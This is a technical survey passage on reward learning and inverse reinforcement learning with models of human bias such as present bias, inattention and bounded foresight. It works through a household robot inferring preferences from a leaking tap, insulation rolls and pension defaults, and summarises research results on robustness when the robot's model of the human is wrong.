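**Active choices.** A mortgage lender could require every buyer to tick "insulate" or "leave bare" before the sale goes through. When one firm required new employees to decide within 30 days whether to join its pension plan, about 95% made a choice. The share who joined was between the rates under opt-in and automatic enrolment, and slightly closer to the automatic rate. Forcing a decision removes the default but not present bias. Alice may refuse if the form offers an installation this Saturday but accept if it offers one in the spring.

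**Changed defaults.** In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed that economists infer a person's preferences only from choices that stay the same when the default or the presentation changes. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, object that researchers usually see each person choose only once, just as Alice bought one house with one default, so they compare groups of people instead. In their example, 40% of customers let a company use their data if they have to opt in, and 65% do if they have to opt out. Suppose a builder randomly varies the default on new houses and gets the same percentages, so that 40% of buyers get loft insulation when they have to ask for it and 65% do when it is included unless they decline.

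| Buyers | Share | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for insulation when the default is a bare loft | 40% | Want it |
| Decline insulation when it is the default | 35% | Don't want it |
| Accept either default | 25% | Unknown |

Among the 75% who would make the same choice under both defaults, 53% want insulation. Among all buyers, the share is between 40% and 65%. The calculation assumes that the default doesn't change what people want, that nobody rejects an option just because it is the default, and that people who choose consistently want what they choose. The last assumption would fail if many buyers wrongly believed that insulation causes damp, because they would make the same mistake under both defaults.

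A robot could use these figures to interpret a loft. If the house came with insulation unless the buyer declined it, a bare loft shows that the buyer didn't want any. If the default was a bare loft, then of every 60 buyers with bare lofts, 35 didn't want insulation and 25 might have wanted it. The robot couldn't tell which group Alice was in.

The unknown group can be much larger. At four companies that Beshears and colleagues describe, automatic enrolment raised pension participation by 50 to 67 percentage points, so this method would leave at least half of the employees unclassified. Goldin and Reck suggest estimating the unknown preferences from similar people who choose consistently, but this works only if the two groups want the same things after adjusting for observable differences. In their pension data, employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they wanted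 to enrol.

**Stated wishes.** The robot could ask Alice. At one company, two-thirds of the employees surveyed said they were saving too little, and a third of those planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. Beshears and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't take such statements at face value, but that it would be strange to ignore a person's own view of what they want. The robot can also ask about things that behaviour can't show, such as how Alice would feel about an installation next spring and how sure she is. Relying on her answers assumes she isn't just saying what sounds responsible. If she says one thing and does another, giving her words more weight than her actions is again a value judgement.

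**Informed choices.** Someone could show Alice how much heat she is losing and see whether she changes her mind. This assumes that the information is accurate, but engineers' models may overstate the savings. It also assumes that she takes it in. In one experiment, a two-page survey explaining to employees that they were missing free money from their employer's pension plan didn't lead them to sign up. So if Alice reads a leaflet and does nothing, the robot learns very little. Beshears and colleagues would give more weight to people with years of relevant training and no conflict of interest. In Alice's case that might be a heating engineer who doesn't sell insulation, although the engineer's own loft would show the engineer's preferences rather than Alice's.

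Since every method can fail, Beshears and colleagues recommend using them together. They think governments should offer advice only when the different measures tend to agree, and should leave people free to ignore it. Suppose Alice says she wants insulation and ticks the box for a spring installation, but moves out of an insulated house and leaves her next loft uninsulated for ten years. These measures disagree, so by their rule the government should not advise her.

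## Reward learning that models human mistakes

A designer who can't change the defaults on new houses or send people into other homes for a winter can still give the robot a more realistic model of humans. Researchers have proposed several models that allow for particular mistakes. The ambiguity theorem applies to all of them, so each relies on something the robot can't learn from behaviour, such as a list of possible biases or a set of tasks where the reward is already known.

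### The café and the doughnut shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled people who can have false beliefs and who can abandon a plan when a temptation gets close. Their human model is a Boltzmann rule with hyperbolic discounting:

P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(β EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

U(s, a) is the utility of an action, d is how many steps away it is, and k sets how steeply the person discounts. The action a′ is what the person expects to do next. A naive person predicts a′ with a delay of d + 1, as if they would still discount from today's standpoint when the time came. A sophisticated person predicts it with a delay of 0, the delay they will use when they choose. The person also assigns probabilities to facts they are unsure of, such as whether a noodle shop is open, and updates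 them on seeing the shop.

The algorithm receives a map and the path somebody took. It calculates how likely that path is under each combination in a grid of possible utilities, beliefs, values of k and β, and types of person (no discounting, naive or sophisticated). All values start out equally likely within fixed ranges.

In one example, Alice sets off along the shortest path to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A closer branch of the same shop was open, so this was a poor route even if she wanted a doughnut all along. Suppose, to simplify the paper's model, that a doughnut is worth 6, the café is worth 10, and k is 1, so each value is divided by one plus the number of steps away. When she sets off, the shop is three steps away and the café is four, so the doughnut counts as 6/4 = 1.5 and the café as 10/5 = 2, and she heads for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut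 counts as 6 and the café, one step further on, as 5, so she goes in.

Alice's detour implies that the café is worth between 7.5 and 12 to her. Below 7.5, she would not have set off for it, and above 12, she would have walked past the doughnuts. Evans and colleagues found the same pattern with the full model, from which they inferred that Alice was either naive or acting very randomly. If she was naive, she valued the café more than the doughnut shop, but not much more.

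Evans and colleagues also gave their model three trips by one person, who ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once by a long route that avoided the doughnut shop. A model without time inconsistency infers that this person prefers doughnuts. Their model, which includes it, gave a 59% probability that the person prefers the café. Of 50 human judges who saw the same trips, 27 (54%) chose the café. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement, but the judges' split is too close to even to show which preference most people would infer.

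The judges' explanations are better evidence. After seeing two trips that suggested the person liked the café, 120 people rated possible reasons for single trips and gave the highest ratings to yielding to temptation or avoiding it. Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without that background, and mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The model also ranked temptation lower in that case. These results don't show that the inferences were correct, because the person in the pictures had no real preferences to check them against. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority.

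### Learning the bias from many tasks

A model with the wrong bias can be as misleading as one with none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but finishes late because they underestimated the work. A robot that attributes everything to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

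Shah, Gundotra and colleagues therefore tried to learn the human model from data. They simulated people with various biases in random 14-by-14 gridworlds with rewards or penalties on seven squares, using 8,000 policies for each kind of person. The learned model was a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the steps of planning but whose weights can adapt to a biased planner.

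The algorithm has two versions, each intended to get around the ambiguity theorem. The first is given the true rewards in 7,000 of the gridworlds, learns how the person plans, and then infers the rewards in the other 1,000. The second is given no true rewards, so it starts with a network that plans almost optimally, then adjusts that network and its estimates of the rewards together. Both versions assume that a person plans in the same way in every gridworld.

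The table shows the reward a robot earned by acting on what it had inferred, as a percentage of the maximum. Each figure is an average over six kinds of person, one optimal and five biased.

| Human model | People who make no random errors | The same people with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% |
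| Network that learns the bias, some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Network that learns the bias, no rewards known | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimality | 96% | 48% |

When people made no random errors, learning their bias did no better than assuming they were optimal. A biased person in these gridworlds usually still reaches the best square, and a robot that knows where that square is can go there and stay. Using a network in place of an exact planner lost about nine points, because the network plans only approximately. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues concluded that this loss "dwarfed" the benefit of learning the bias. In their results for people who did make random errors, learning compared more favorably, because the exact planner did badly.

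In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) removed the planner and trained a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, using examples where they knew both. With 5,000 examples, it scored close to the maximum for every kind of person in the same gridworlds. It also worked on simulated robot arms. In one test, the demonstrator reached towards where an object should go but never picked it up. A robot trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true reward.

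The method needs no theory of human error, but the people it is later applied to must behave like the people in its training data. Schwarzer and colleagues used simulated demonstrators and 1,280 tasks for each robot-arm experiment, with 10,000 labelled states per task. In a harder version with misleading demonstrations, cutting this to 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.50 on a reaching task and from 0.78 to 0.02 on a pick-and-place task. The equivalent for homes would be data from many households whose true preferences were already known.

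Even unlimited data would not remove the ambiguity. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that their method approaches the average of the rewards that fit the behaviour, weighted by how common each is. Suppose Alice and her neighbour both leave rolls of insulation in the hall, but only Alice would gain from having them laid. The method would infer the same reward for both, somewhere between their actual rewards.

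### Two systems and one doughnut

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, uses a model from psychology that divides decision-making into a fast, automatic system 1 and a slow, deliberate system 2. Each has its own reward function, r₁ and r₂, and its own discount factor, γ₁ and γ₂. The person picks the action with the highest value of

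V(a) = r₂(a) − ψ (r₁(a*) − r₁(a))

Here, a* is the best action by system 1's rewards, and ψ sets how hard it is to do anything else. Suppose a dieter's r₁ is 1 for a doughnut and 0 for a kale smoothie, while r₂ is −1 for the doughnut and 1 for the smoothie. The doughnut's value is −1 and the smoothie's is 1 − ψ, so the dieter drinks the smoothie only if ψ is at most 2. For a snack tomorrow, the limit rises to 2γ₂/γ₁, which is 4 if γ₂ is 0.9 and γ₁ is 0.45. A dieter with ψ at 3 would then eat the doughnut today but order the smoothie for tomorrow.

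For sequences of actions, Peysakhovich shows that one version of the model amounts to maximising V₂ + ψV₁, where V₁ and V₂ are the two systems' total discounted rewards. The algorithm searches for the reward functions that make the observed actions most likely. Peysakhovich reports that ordinary IRL can get such a person's goals badly wrong and suggest changes that leave them worse off, while the adapted algorithm infers the goals correctly.

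"Correctly" depends on treating r₂ as what the person really wants, which Peysakhovich states as an assumption. This is a value judgement that is not always obvious, since a liking for doughnuts is also one of the person's own preferences. The two rewards can also be hard to tell apart. If both systems discount at the same rate, maximising V₂ + ψV₁ is the same as maximising the single reward r₂ + ψr₁, so a robot can infer only the sum from behaviour. It would need to see choices about different dates, such as the kale order, to separate the two rewards.

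### Choosing a policy once

Nobody's repeated failures are independent, which is the difficulty that Laidlaw and Dragan illustrated with the walk to work. Their remedy, the Boltzmann policy distribution, applies the exponential rule to whole policies in place of single actions:

p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the expected total reward from following policy π. Since one policy covers every day, a person who takes route A on Monday will probably take it again on Tuesday, even if route B is better. The formula covers far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to generate them from random inputs. As a person acts, the robot gives more weight to the policies that fit the person's actions.

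Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook soup together. With less than three minutes of a person's play, it predicted that player's actions almost as well as a model trained on many other people's games. It needed no human recordings in advance, but it needed the rules of the game and the reward function. They expect the model to improve reward inference too, but left that to future work.

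Suppose Bob drops a shirt every evening and has settled on either always picking it up or always leaving it, and that the policy he prefers is worth 2 more in total than the other. With β at 0.5, he follows the policy he prefers with probability 73%. A robot that started with even odds and saw him leave a shirt would put the odds at 2.7 to 1 that he wants his shirts on the floor. Watching more evenings would not change those odds, because every evening follows from the same choice. In the ordinary Boltzmann model, ten evenings took the odds to 148 to 1.

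This version's weakness is that J adds up reward over the whole future. If the better policy were worth 10 more in total, the odds would reach 148 to 1 on the first evening. Laidlaw and Dragan acknowledge that their model, like the one it replaces, assumes people are probably close to optimal, and that it may do poorly for someone who isn't.

### Foresight that varies with the situation

A driver may plan several seconds ahead on an empty road and only a moment ahead in traffic. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) builds this variation into a method called SC-AIRL. It extends AIRL, which trains two networks against each other. One network learns to tell a person's actions from those of a simulated copy, and its scores become the reward that the copy learns to earn. When the copy's actions are hard to tell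 from the person's, the reward explains the person's behaviour under the assumed human model.

Standard AIRL assumes that people plan without any limit on how far they look ahead. SC-AIRL trains several copies on one shared reward. Each adds up the reward explicitly over a different number of steps, h, and uses a learned estimate for everything beyond. A further network then looks at the current state s and decides how much weight each copy should get:

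π(a | s) = Σ p(h | s) π_h(a | s)

Kim and colleagues applied it to recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The crossing task had a 30-second limit, and each participant completed between 85 and 146 attempts. The table shows how often each model's most probable action matched the participant's in situations held out of training.

| Model | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
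|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One fixed planning depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within each attempt | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| SC-AIRL, depth varies with the state | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Behaviour cloning, no reward | 0.689 | 0.794 |

On the crossing task, most of the improvement over standard AIRL came simply from limiting the planning depth. On the highway, nearly half came from letting the depth vary from moment to moment. The method requires a simulator and a list of possible depths, which were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for the crossing. Kim and colleagues also gave the simulated copies some of the task's outcomes directly, including a penalty for collisions, so the method had to infer only part of the reward from behaviour.

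### Why better predictions don't mean a better reward

Behaviour cloning, which only learns to copy actions, predicted participants better than SC-AIRL on both tasks. It has no reward function, so accurate prediction doesn't require a correct one.

SC-AIRL's extra predictive accuracy also seems to have come mainly from its model of planning, because the rewards it inferred were much like those of standard AIRL. The two methods' rewards had an average correlation of about 0.75 on the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway, only slightly lower than the correlation between two training runs of SC-AIRL itself (about 0.80 and 0.87). If standard AIRL had the participants' preferences wrong, SC-AIRL probably has them wrong in a similar way. Kim and colleagues say they do not treat the inferred reward as the true one or use it where the dynamics differ.

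The gridworld experiments by Shah and colleagues show how far prediction and reward can come apart, because there the true reward is known. These are their results for an optimal person, with predictions tested after the researchers had moved the walls:

| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Reward earned, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and reward learned together from a random start | 72.4% | 2.6% |
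| Exact planner that assumes near-optimality | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The best predictor learned almost worthless rewards. Nothing kept its planner close to rational, so the model could store what it learned about the person in the planner and leave the reward meaningless. The exact planner's low score is partly an artefact, because a square often has several equally good moves and the person takes only one. The right-hand column matters most for a cleaning robot, but researchers can calculate its values only when they know the true reward, which they don't for Kim and colleagues' participants.

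Observing people in more varied conditions would test an inferred reward more rigorously than predicting more of their behavior under the same conditions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that an inferred reward will carry over to new environments if the observed environments differ enough in their dynamics, even when the data don't completely determine the reward.

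### Attention, habit and present bias

Inattention was probably behind many of the leaks and dead smoke alarms in real homes, and a 2025 method models it directly. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, assume that people plan with a simplified picture of the world that leaves some objects out. The probability of using a picture C rises exponentially with

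V(s, π_C) − |C| + H(s, C)

The first term is how well the person would really do if they planned with that picture, |C| is the number of objects in it, and H is a bias towards or against noticing certain kinds of object. A driver from southern California, for instance, might be biased against noticing ice.

To apply this formula to Alice's tap, suppose noticing it would improve her life by 4. After subtracting 1 for the extra object, she would notice it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−3)), or 95%. With a bias of −7 against noticing taps, the probability falls to 1.8%. In this model people tend to notice what matters, so a strong bias is needed to explain why somebody overlooks something important.

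Banerjee and colleagues tested whether they could recover such biases from simulated drivers on small road maps. The estimates were good for ice and traffic cones but worse for parked cars, because hitting a parked car is so harmful that most drivers notice the car whatever their bias. The researchers also tested whether standard IRL could explain a driver who ignored ice if they added a reward for driving on it. Even after they tuned the noise and discount factor, the imitation was erratic and mostly crossed one of two ice patches, whereas the driver had crossed both about equally often.

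In a more realistic simulator built on recorded traffic, the method needed at least 12 minutes of driving per driver. All the biased drivers were simulated, and the algorithm knew their reward function. A household robot would have to infer a person's reward and attention together, which Banerjee and colleagues leave to future work.

Habit has had less attention. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) gives simulated people a habit controller, which triggers a set action when a cue appears. According to the paper, habits are hard to tell from deliberate acts by observation, so the simulated habits come from psychological studies and questionnaires. A robot could use such a list to guess that Bob's trips to the hall drawer might be habitual. But the project aims to make simulated people behave realistically, and doesn't infer what anyone wants.

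The most relevant recent work on present bias comes from economics. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) study sophisticated people, who anticipate their own present bias. They prove that for any values of the present bias b and the ordinary discount factor δ, some utility function fits such a person's choices perfectly. To estimate b and δ, a researcher needs circumstances that change the future consequences of a choice without changing its immediate ones. For example, a notice that water prices will double next year makes a dripping tap more expensive later but no harder to fix today.

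Two such circumstances usually narrow b and δ down to a few possible pairs. In practice, Abbring and colleagues found that data give a precise estimate of b times δ but a poor estimate of either alone. A person with b = 0.75 and little ordinary discounting behaves much like one with no present bias who discounts steeply, yet only the first tends to abandon plans. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for reversed decisions, or for people who pay to restrict their own future choices. Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, proves that the way choices change over a fixed period can reveal b, δ and the utilities of a sophisticated person. A robot that sees one room observes neither these behaviors nor how choices change over time.

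### Inattention in the likelihood of one room

All these methods use a record of actions or a full policy. To apply one to a single observed state, a designer could replace the human model inside the likelihood that Shah and colleagues derived for RLSP and leave the rest of the calculation as it was:

p(s₀ | θ, n) = Σ p(s₋ₜ) Π P(s′ | s, a) π(a | s; θ, n)

The new parameter n is the chance that the person thinks of a problem on a given day, which was 2% in the example of the leaking tap. If Alice repairs her tap with probability p when she thinks of it, the chance that it still leaks after T days is

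(1 − np)ᵀ

The chance that a leak lasts a given time depends only on the product of n and p. In that example, p was 0.881 if Alice wanted the tap fixed, which gave a 59% chance of a leak lasting 30 days. The chance is the same for someone who doesn't want the tap fixed, and so has a p of 0.119, but who thinks of it on about 15% of days. Seeing more taps of the same age wouldn't distinguish these two people, so the robot has to learn n from another source.

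It could use problems that nearly everybody wants solved, much as Shah, Gundotra and colleagues used tasks with known rewards. Sacramento's leaks lasted about 30 days on average before the city sent notices, which implies a 3.3% chance of repair per day. If almost all those households wanted the repair, and p was 0.881, they thought of the leak on about 3.8% of days. Estimating that figure to within 20% would require following about 100 leaks from start to finish, or checking about 165 homes once each, 30 days after the leak began.

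That is a modest amount of data, but this assumes all households are equally attentive. If they were, half of Sacramento's leaks should have ended within about 21 days. The actual median was 10 days, though notices were sent during the period it covers. Some households probably notice leaks quickly and others hardly ever do, so an average is little help in working out which kind Alice's is.

The robot would learn more about Alice herself if someone reminded her of the leak, because n would be close to 1 for that day. If she still left it, the odds that she doesn't want it fixed would rise by a factor of 7.4, compared with 1.6 for the whole 30 days in which she rarely thought of it. This only works if she has time to act that day.

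### Present bias and the rolls in the hall

Present bias could enter the same likelihood through the values that determine π. The robot would calculate the rewards after the current step from how the person expects to behave, then multiply them by b. A naive person expects to behave as if b were 1 from the next step onwards.

A half-finished project can then be informative, as the detour to the doughnut shop was. Suppose buying insulation takes effort worth 1, laying it a day later takes effort worth 6, and the resulting warmth is worth w. Suppose also that each job comes up once, nobody makes random errors, δ is 1, and b is 0.5 for people with present bias. A naive Alice buys the rolls if −1 + 0.5(w − 6) is above zero, so w must exceed 8. She later lays them only if −6 + 0.5w is above zero, so w must exceed 12.

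| State of the house | No present bias | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare loft, no rolls | w below 7 | w below 8 | w below 12 |
| Rolls in the hall | Never happens | w between 8 and 12 | Never happens |
| Insulated loft | w above 7 | w above 12 | w above 12 |

If the robot has all this information and finds rolls in the hall, it can infer that Alice is naive and that the warmth is worth more to her than the effort of laying them. A robot that models humans as near-optimal would have to attribute the rolls to random error or conclude that she likes them there.

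The inference depends heavily on b, though. At b = 0.75, the range for w shrinks to between 7.3 and 8, and above b = 0.83 a naive person never leaves the rolls unlaid. The meta-analysis of present bias put the average b for rewards other than money between 0.643 and 0.857. The range for w is 7.6 to 9.3 at b = 0.643, but there is no range at b = 0.857, and individuals differ more than averages do. Chan and colleagues found that a robot can often do well if it assumes the right type of bias but the wrong strength, but their robot watched up to 30 actions.

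These models would also take more computing power. A person who has stopped noticing a leak will probably not notice it tomorrow either, so the robot has to include the person's awareness in the state it tracks. With 20 objects that a person may or may not notice, each arrangement of the room becomes about a million possible states for RLSP to enumerate. Lindner and colleagues' Deep RLSP avoids this enumeration but would need a simulator of inattentive people to learn from.

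Nobody appears to have published a test of either idea. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) infers a person's goal from one snapshot, such as which gem someone in a grid is heading for, but its examples show people pursuing a goal rather than neglecting chores. A first experiment could use the original RLSP gridworlds. The simulated Alice would want the train to keep running but notice a flat battery on only one step in ten. Researchers would then infer rewards from the stopped train using the old and new human models, and compare the results.

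## Limiting harm when the model of the human may be wrong

A robot that models inattention but not procrastination might remind Alice about her leaking tap. If she already knows about the leak and keeps putting off the repair, she will probably ignore the reminder, and the robot will take that as evidence that she doesn't want the tap fixed. Designers can't list every human failing in advance, so researchers have also looked for ways to limit the damage when the robot's model of the human is wrong. The robot can spread its belief over several models, keep considering many possible rewards, collect more evidence, or restrict what it does with its conclusions.

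### A 5% chance that Alice isn't paying attention

A robot that was certain Alice considered the repair every day reached odds of about 10²⁶ to 1 that she didn't want it. Suppose it now gives that model a weight of 95%, and gives the other 5% to the model in which she thinks of the tap on only 2% of days. It still starts with even odds on what she wants. The probability of 30 days without a repair becomes a weighted average over the two models:

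If she doesn't want it fixed: 0.95 × 0.022 + 0.05 × 0.931 ≈ 0.068

If she wants it fixed: 0.95 × (2 × 10⁻²⁸) + 0.05 × 0.587 ≈ 0.029

Dividing 0.068 by 0.029 gives odds of about 2.3 to 1 that Alice doesn't want the repair. If she wanted the tap fixed, she could easily leave it for a month through inattention, though she would almost never do so if she were attentive. Giving the inattentive model a weight of 5% is enough to keep that explanation plausible. The long leak is also evidence against the attentive model whatever Alice wants, so the weight on the inattentive model rises from 5% to 78%.

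The odds now peak at about 14 to 1 on the third day, while it is still believable that Alice considers the repair daily. They then fall to about 2 to 1 by day 40 before slowly rising again.

A designer doesn't need to get the 5% weight on the inattentive model exactly right. At 1%, the odds after 30 days would be about 5 to 1 against Alice wanting a working tap, and at 0.1% they would be about 39 to 1 against. Hedging also lets the robot use what it knows about people in general. If it started at 99 to 1 that Alice wants a working tap, since nearly everyone does, it would end at about 43 to 1 with the 5% weight.

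The alternative has to be a model in which neglect is likely. If the 5% went to a Boltzmann model with a β one tenth as large, the odds would still be about 10 billion to 1 that Alice doesn't want the repair, because even a very erratic Alice would have fixed the tap within a month if she had considered it every day.

### Estimating β and noticing a bad fit

Designers often set β to a standard value. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) recommends estimating it from real data for each kind of feedback. In its simulations and user study, overestimating people's rationality could make the inferred reward much less accurate. Fitting β to the data helped even when people had systematic biases that the Boltzmann model doesn't describe.

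A lower β would help with the tap. If the robot used only the attentive model but cut β to a tenth of its value, the odds after 30 days would fall from 10²⁶ to about 400 to 1. But the robot can't estimate β from the tap itself, because the best fit to 30 identical days is a highly consistent Alice who doesn't want the repair. It would need to estimate β from choices where it already knows what she wants, and she may be careful about those choices and still neglect the tap.

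A low estimate of β can also serve as a warning. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot infer β and the reward weights θ together. They keep the overall size of θ fixed, because scaling θ would have the same effect as changing β. If the most probable β is below some threshold for every candidate θ, no candidate explains the person's behaviour well. The robot can then stop and ask, or ignore the evidence and keep its earlier beliefs.

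In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The candidate rewards covered efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right reward. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, a goal that none of the candidates covered, the robot had low confidence in all of them.

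The warning failed when people started from a different position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, and from one of these paths the robot confidently inferred that the laptop mattered. Its confidence was low again when it used all 12 demonstrations.

In a further study, 12 people corrected the arm by pushing it during the task. When a correction concerned something the robot's candidates left out, estimating β brought the robot significantly closer to the intended behaviour than a fixed β did. The two methods did about equally well when the candidates covered it.

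The leaking tap wouldn't trigger this warning, because "Alice doesn't want it fixed" explains every day of the leak. The robot might notice a problem if it also found a new washer, still in its packet, beside the sink, because a near-optimal person doesn't buy a washer for a tap she wants to leave leaking. Bobu and colleagues likewise expect that a robot with many candidate rewards will need a lot of varied input to tell that none of them fits. Even then, the robot can't tell from a low β whether the candidates leave out something Alice cares about or whether she is procrastinating.

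### Keeping every reward that fits

The robot doesn't have to settle on a single reward. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep every reward that fits what people did, given a limit on how far each person may have fallen short of the best behaviour. For person k, somebody declares a limit εₖ, and the method keeps each reward function r for which

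(best possible return under r) − (person k's return under r) ≤ εₖ

The limit covers any reason for falling short, so the method doesn't need a model of bias.

Suppose repairing the tap is worth w to Alice, where w could be anything from −10 to 10, and leaving it is worth 0. She leaves it. If the robot assumes she acts optimally, w can't be above 0. If it allows her to lose up to 4, w can be anything up to 4. The method describes Alice by how often she takes each action, so 30 days of leaving the tap give the same constraint as 3 days. A second person can narrow the range. If a flatmate with the same preferences would repair the tap, and would lose at most 1 by doing so, w must be at least −1.

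If every declared limit is large enough, the true reward always stays in the set of candidate rewards, and each additional person either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the remaining error is small if at least one person behaves almost optimally. They prove that it can also be small even if nobody does well, provided that every seriously wrong reward conflicts with somebody's behaviour and the declared limits are close to people's real shortfalls.

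They tested the second case in a gridworld with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated person knew about only one. They measured error as how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under the inferred reward. As the number of people rose from 1 to 20, the error fell from 0.389 to 0.043. The error of a maximum entropy method, which tends to infer high reward for whatever people do most often, barely fell, from 0.564 to 0.550. The result depends on people making different mistakes. If everyone in a household overlooks the smoke alarm, observing more of them won't reveal that they want it to work.

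The declared limits are the main weakness. If the repair is worth 6 to Alice and the limit is 4, the set excludes the true value, and more data can't restore it. If the limit is 10, her behaviour rules out nothing. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with a generous limit and tightening it while checking performance, but nobody knows the right answer in a real home, so it isn't clear what the robot would check its performance against.

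If the robot needs a single reward, they also have to pick one from the set. Their rule is to choose the reward that most favours people's average behaviour over a poor alternative, such as acting at random. If the robot has only watched Alice, this rule gives w = −10, the strongest possible dislike of a repair. For a neglected chore, the robot would do better to plan with the whole set.

### Caution and the status quo

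Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, describe a way to plan with many possible rewards. Their method starts from a posterior, which is the probability of each reward after seeing the evidence, and chooses the behaviour that maximises

ρ × (average return) + (1 − ρ) × (average return in the worst cases)

The worst cases are the few per cent of possible rewards under which the behaviour does worst. At ρ = 1, the robot considers only the overall average, and at ρ = 0 it considers only the worst cases.

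In one of their examples, a factory machine ages through four stages, and at each stage the owner can replace parts or do nothing. Replacing parts is expensive. Doing nothing is usually cheap, but the chance that it will be very expensive grows as the machine ages. With ρ at 1, the method never replaces anything. With ρ at 0, it always replaces parts in the last stage and sometimes does so in the two stages before it. A cautious robot may therefore do more maintenance than a less cautious one.

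It can also do less, depending on what it compares its results with. Suppose the robot uses the hedged odds for Alice's tap, which give about a 30% chance that she wants it fixed. She loses 10 from the leak if she does, and 1 from an unwanted repair if she doesn't. The robot can judge each action by its total return, or by how much better it is than leaving the tap, as Alice does.

| Measure | Robot's action | She wants it fixed | She doesn't | Worst case |
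|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total return | Repair | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Total return | Leave | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Compared with Alice | Repair | 10 | −1 | −1 |
| Compared with Alice | Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The most cautious robot repairs the tap if it judges actions by total return, because a neglected leak is the worst possible outcome. If it instead compares its return with Alice's, it leaves the tap alone, because copying her can never do worse than she does. Repairing the tap is better on average under both measures, but a robot that compares itself with Alice will repair it only if ρ is above about 0.3.

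Brown and colleagues offer both measures, and found a similar contrast in a gridworld. The demonstrator crossed only white squares, so the robot couldn't tell how bad the red ones were. At its most cautious, the version based on total return took a shortcut through a red square, while the version that compared itself with the demonstrator avoided red. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that a robot using this comparison can still outperform the demonstrator where it is confident about the reward, and copies the demonstrator only where it is unsure. That is sensible if the demonstrator is competent, but with a neglected chore the robot is unsure about the reward and would copy the neglect.

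Caution can't make up for a bad posterior. If the robot had kept its odds of 10²⁶ to 1, the rewards under which Alice wants a repair would be too improbable to affect the worst few per cent, so the robot would leave the tap alone under either measure. Brown and colleagues state that their method doesn't guarantee safety.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a related method that applies the same caution to instructions. The robot treats the reward a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, the method assumes that people tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in those situations. Suppose Alice writes a reward of 1 for a working tap while picturing an empty kitchen floor. Because she pictured no vase, her reward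 is consistent with any attitude to broken vases. A robot that finds a vase on its route to the sink is therefore unsure how much the vase matters, and a cautious robot goes round it.

According to *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), the robot could assume the worst case for each state or for a whole sequence of actions, or compare rewards with a baseline. Brown and colleagues object that a robot that considers only the worst case may refuse to cross an unfamiliar patch of red flooring in case it is lava. The method also models the human, since it assumes that Alice wrote nearly optimal instructions for the kitchen she pictured.

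### Choosing what to observe

Caution helps the robot act despite its uncertainty, but more evidence could reduce that uncertainty. Villin and colleagues tested an active method that chose the most informative of 100 mazes each time. It did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. Some of the mazes it chose were impossible to solve. Unable to reach any goal, the simulated person wandered at random, which showed that they valued the remaining squares equally.

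For people who make mistakes, the method's guarantee includes an extra error proportional to their own shortfall, and more demonstrations don't reduce this error. If the only mistake is in the assumed level of randomness, the upper bound on the shortfall grows with the square of the mismatch, so the bound is 25 times as large for a 50% mismatch as for a 10% mismatch.

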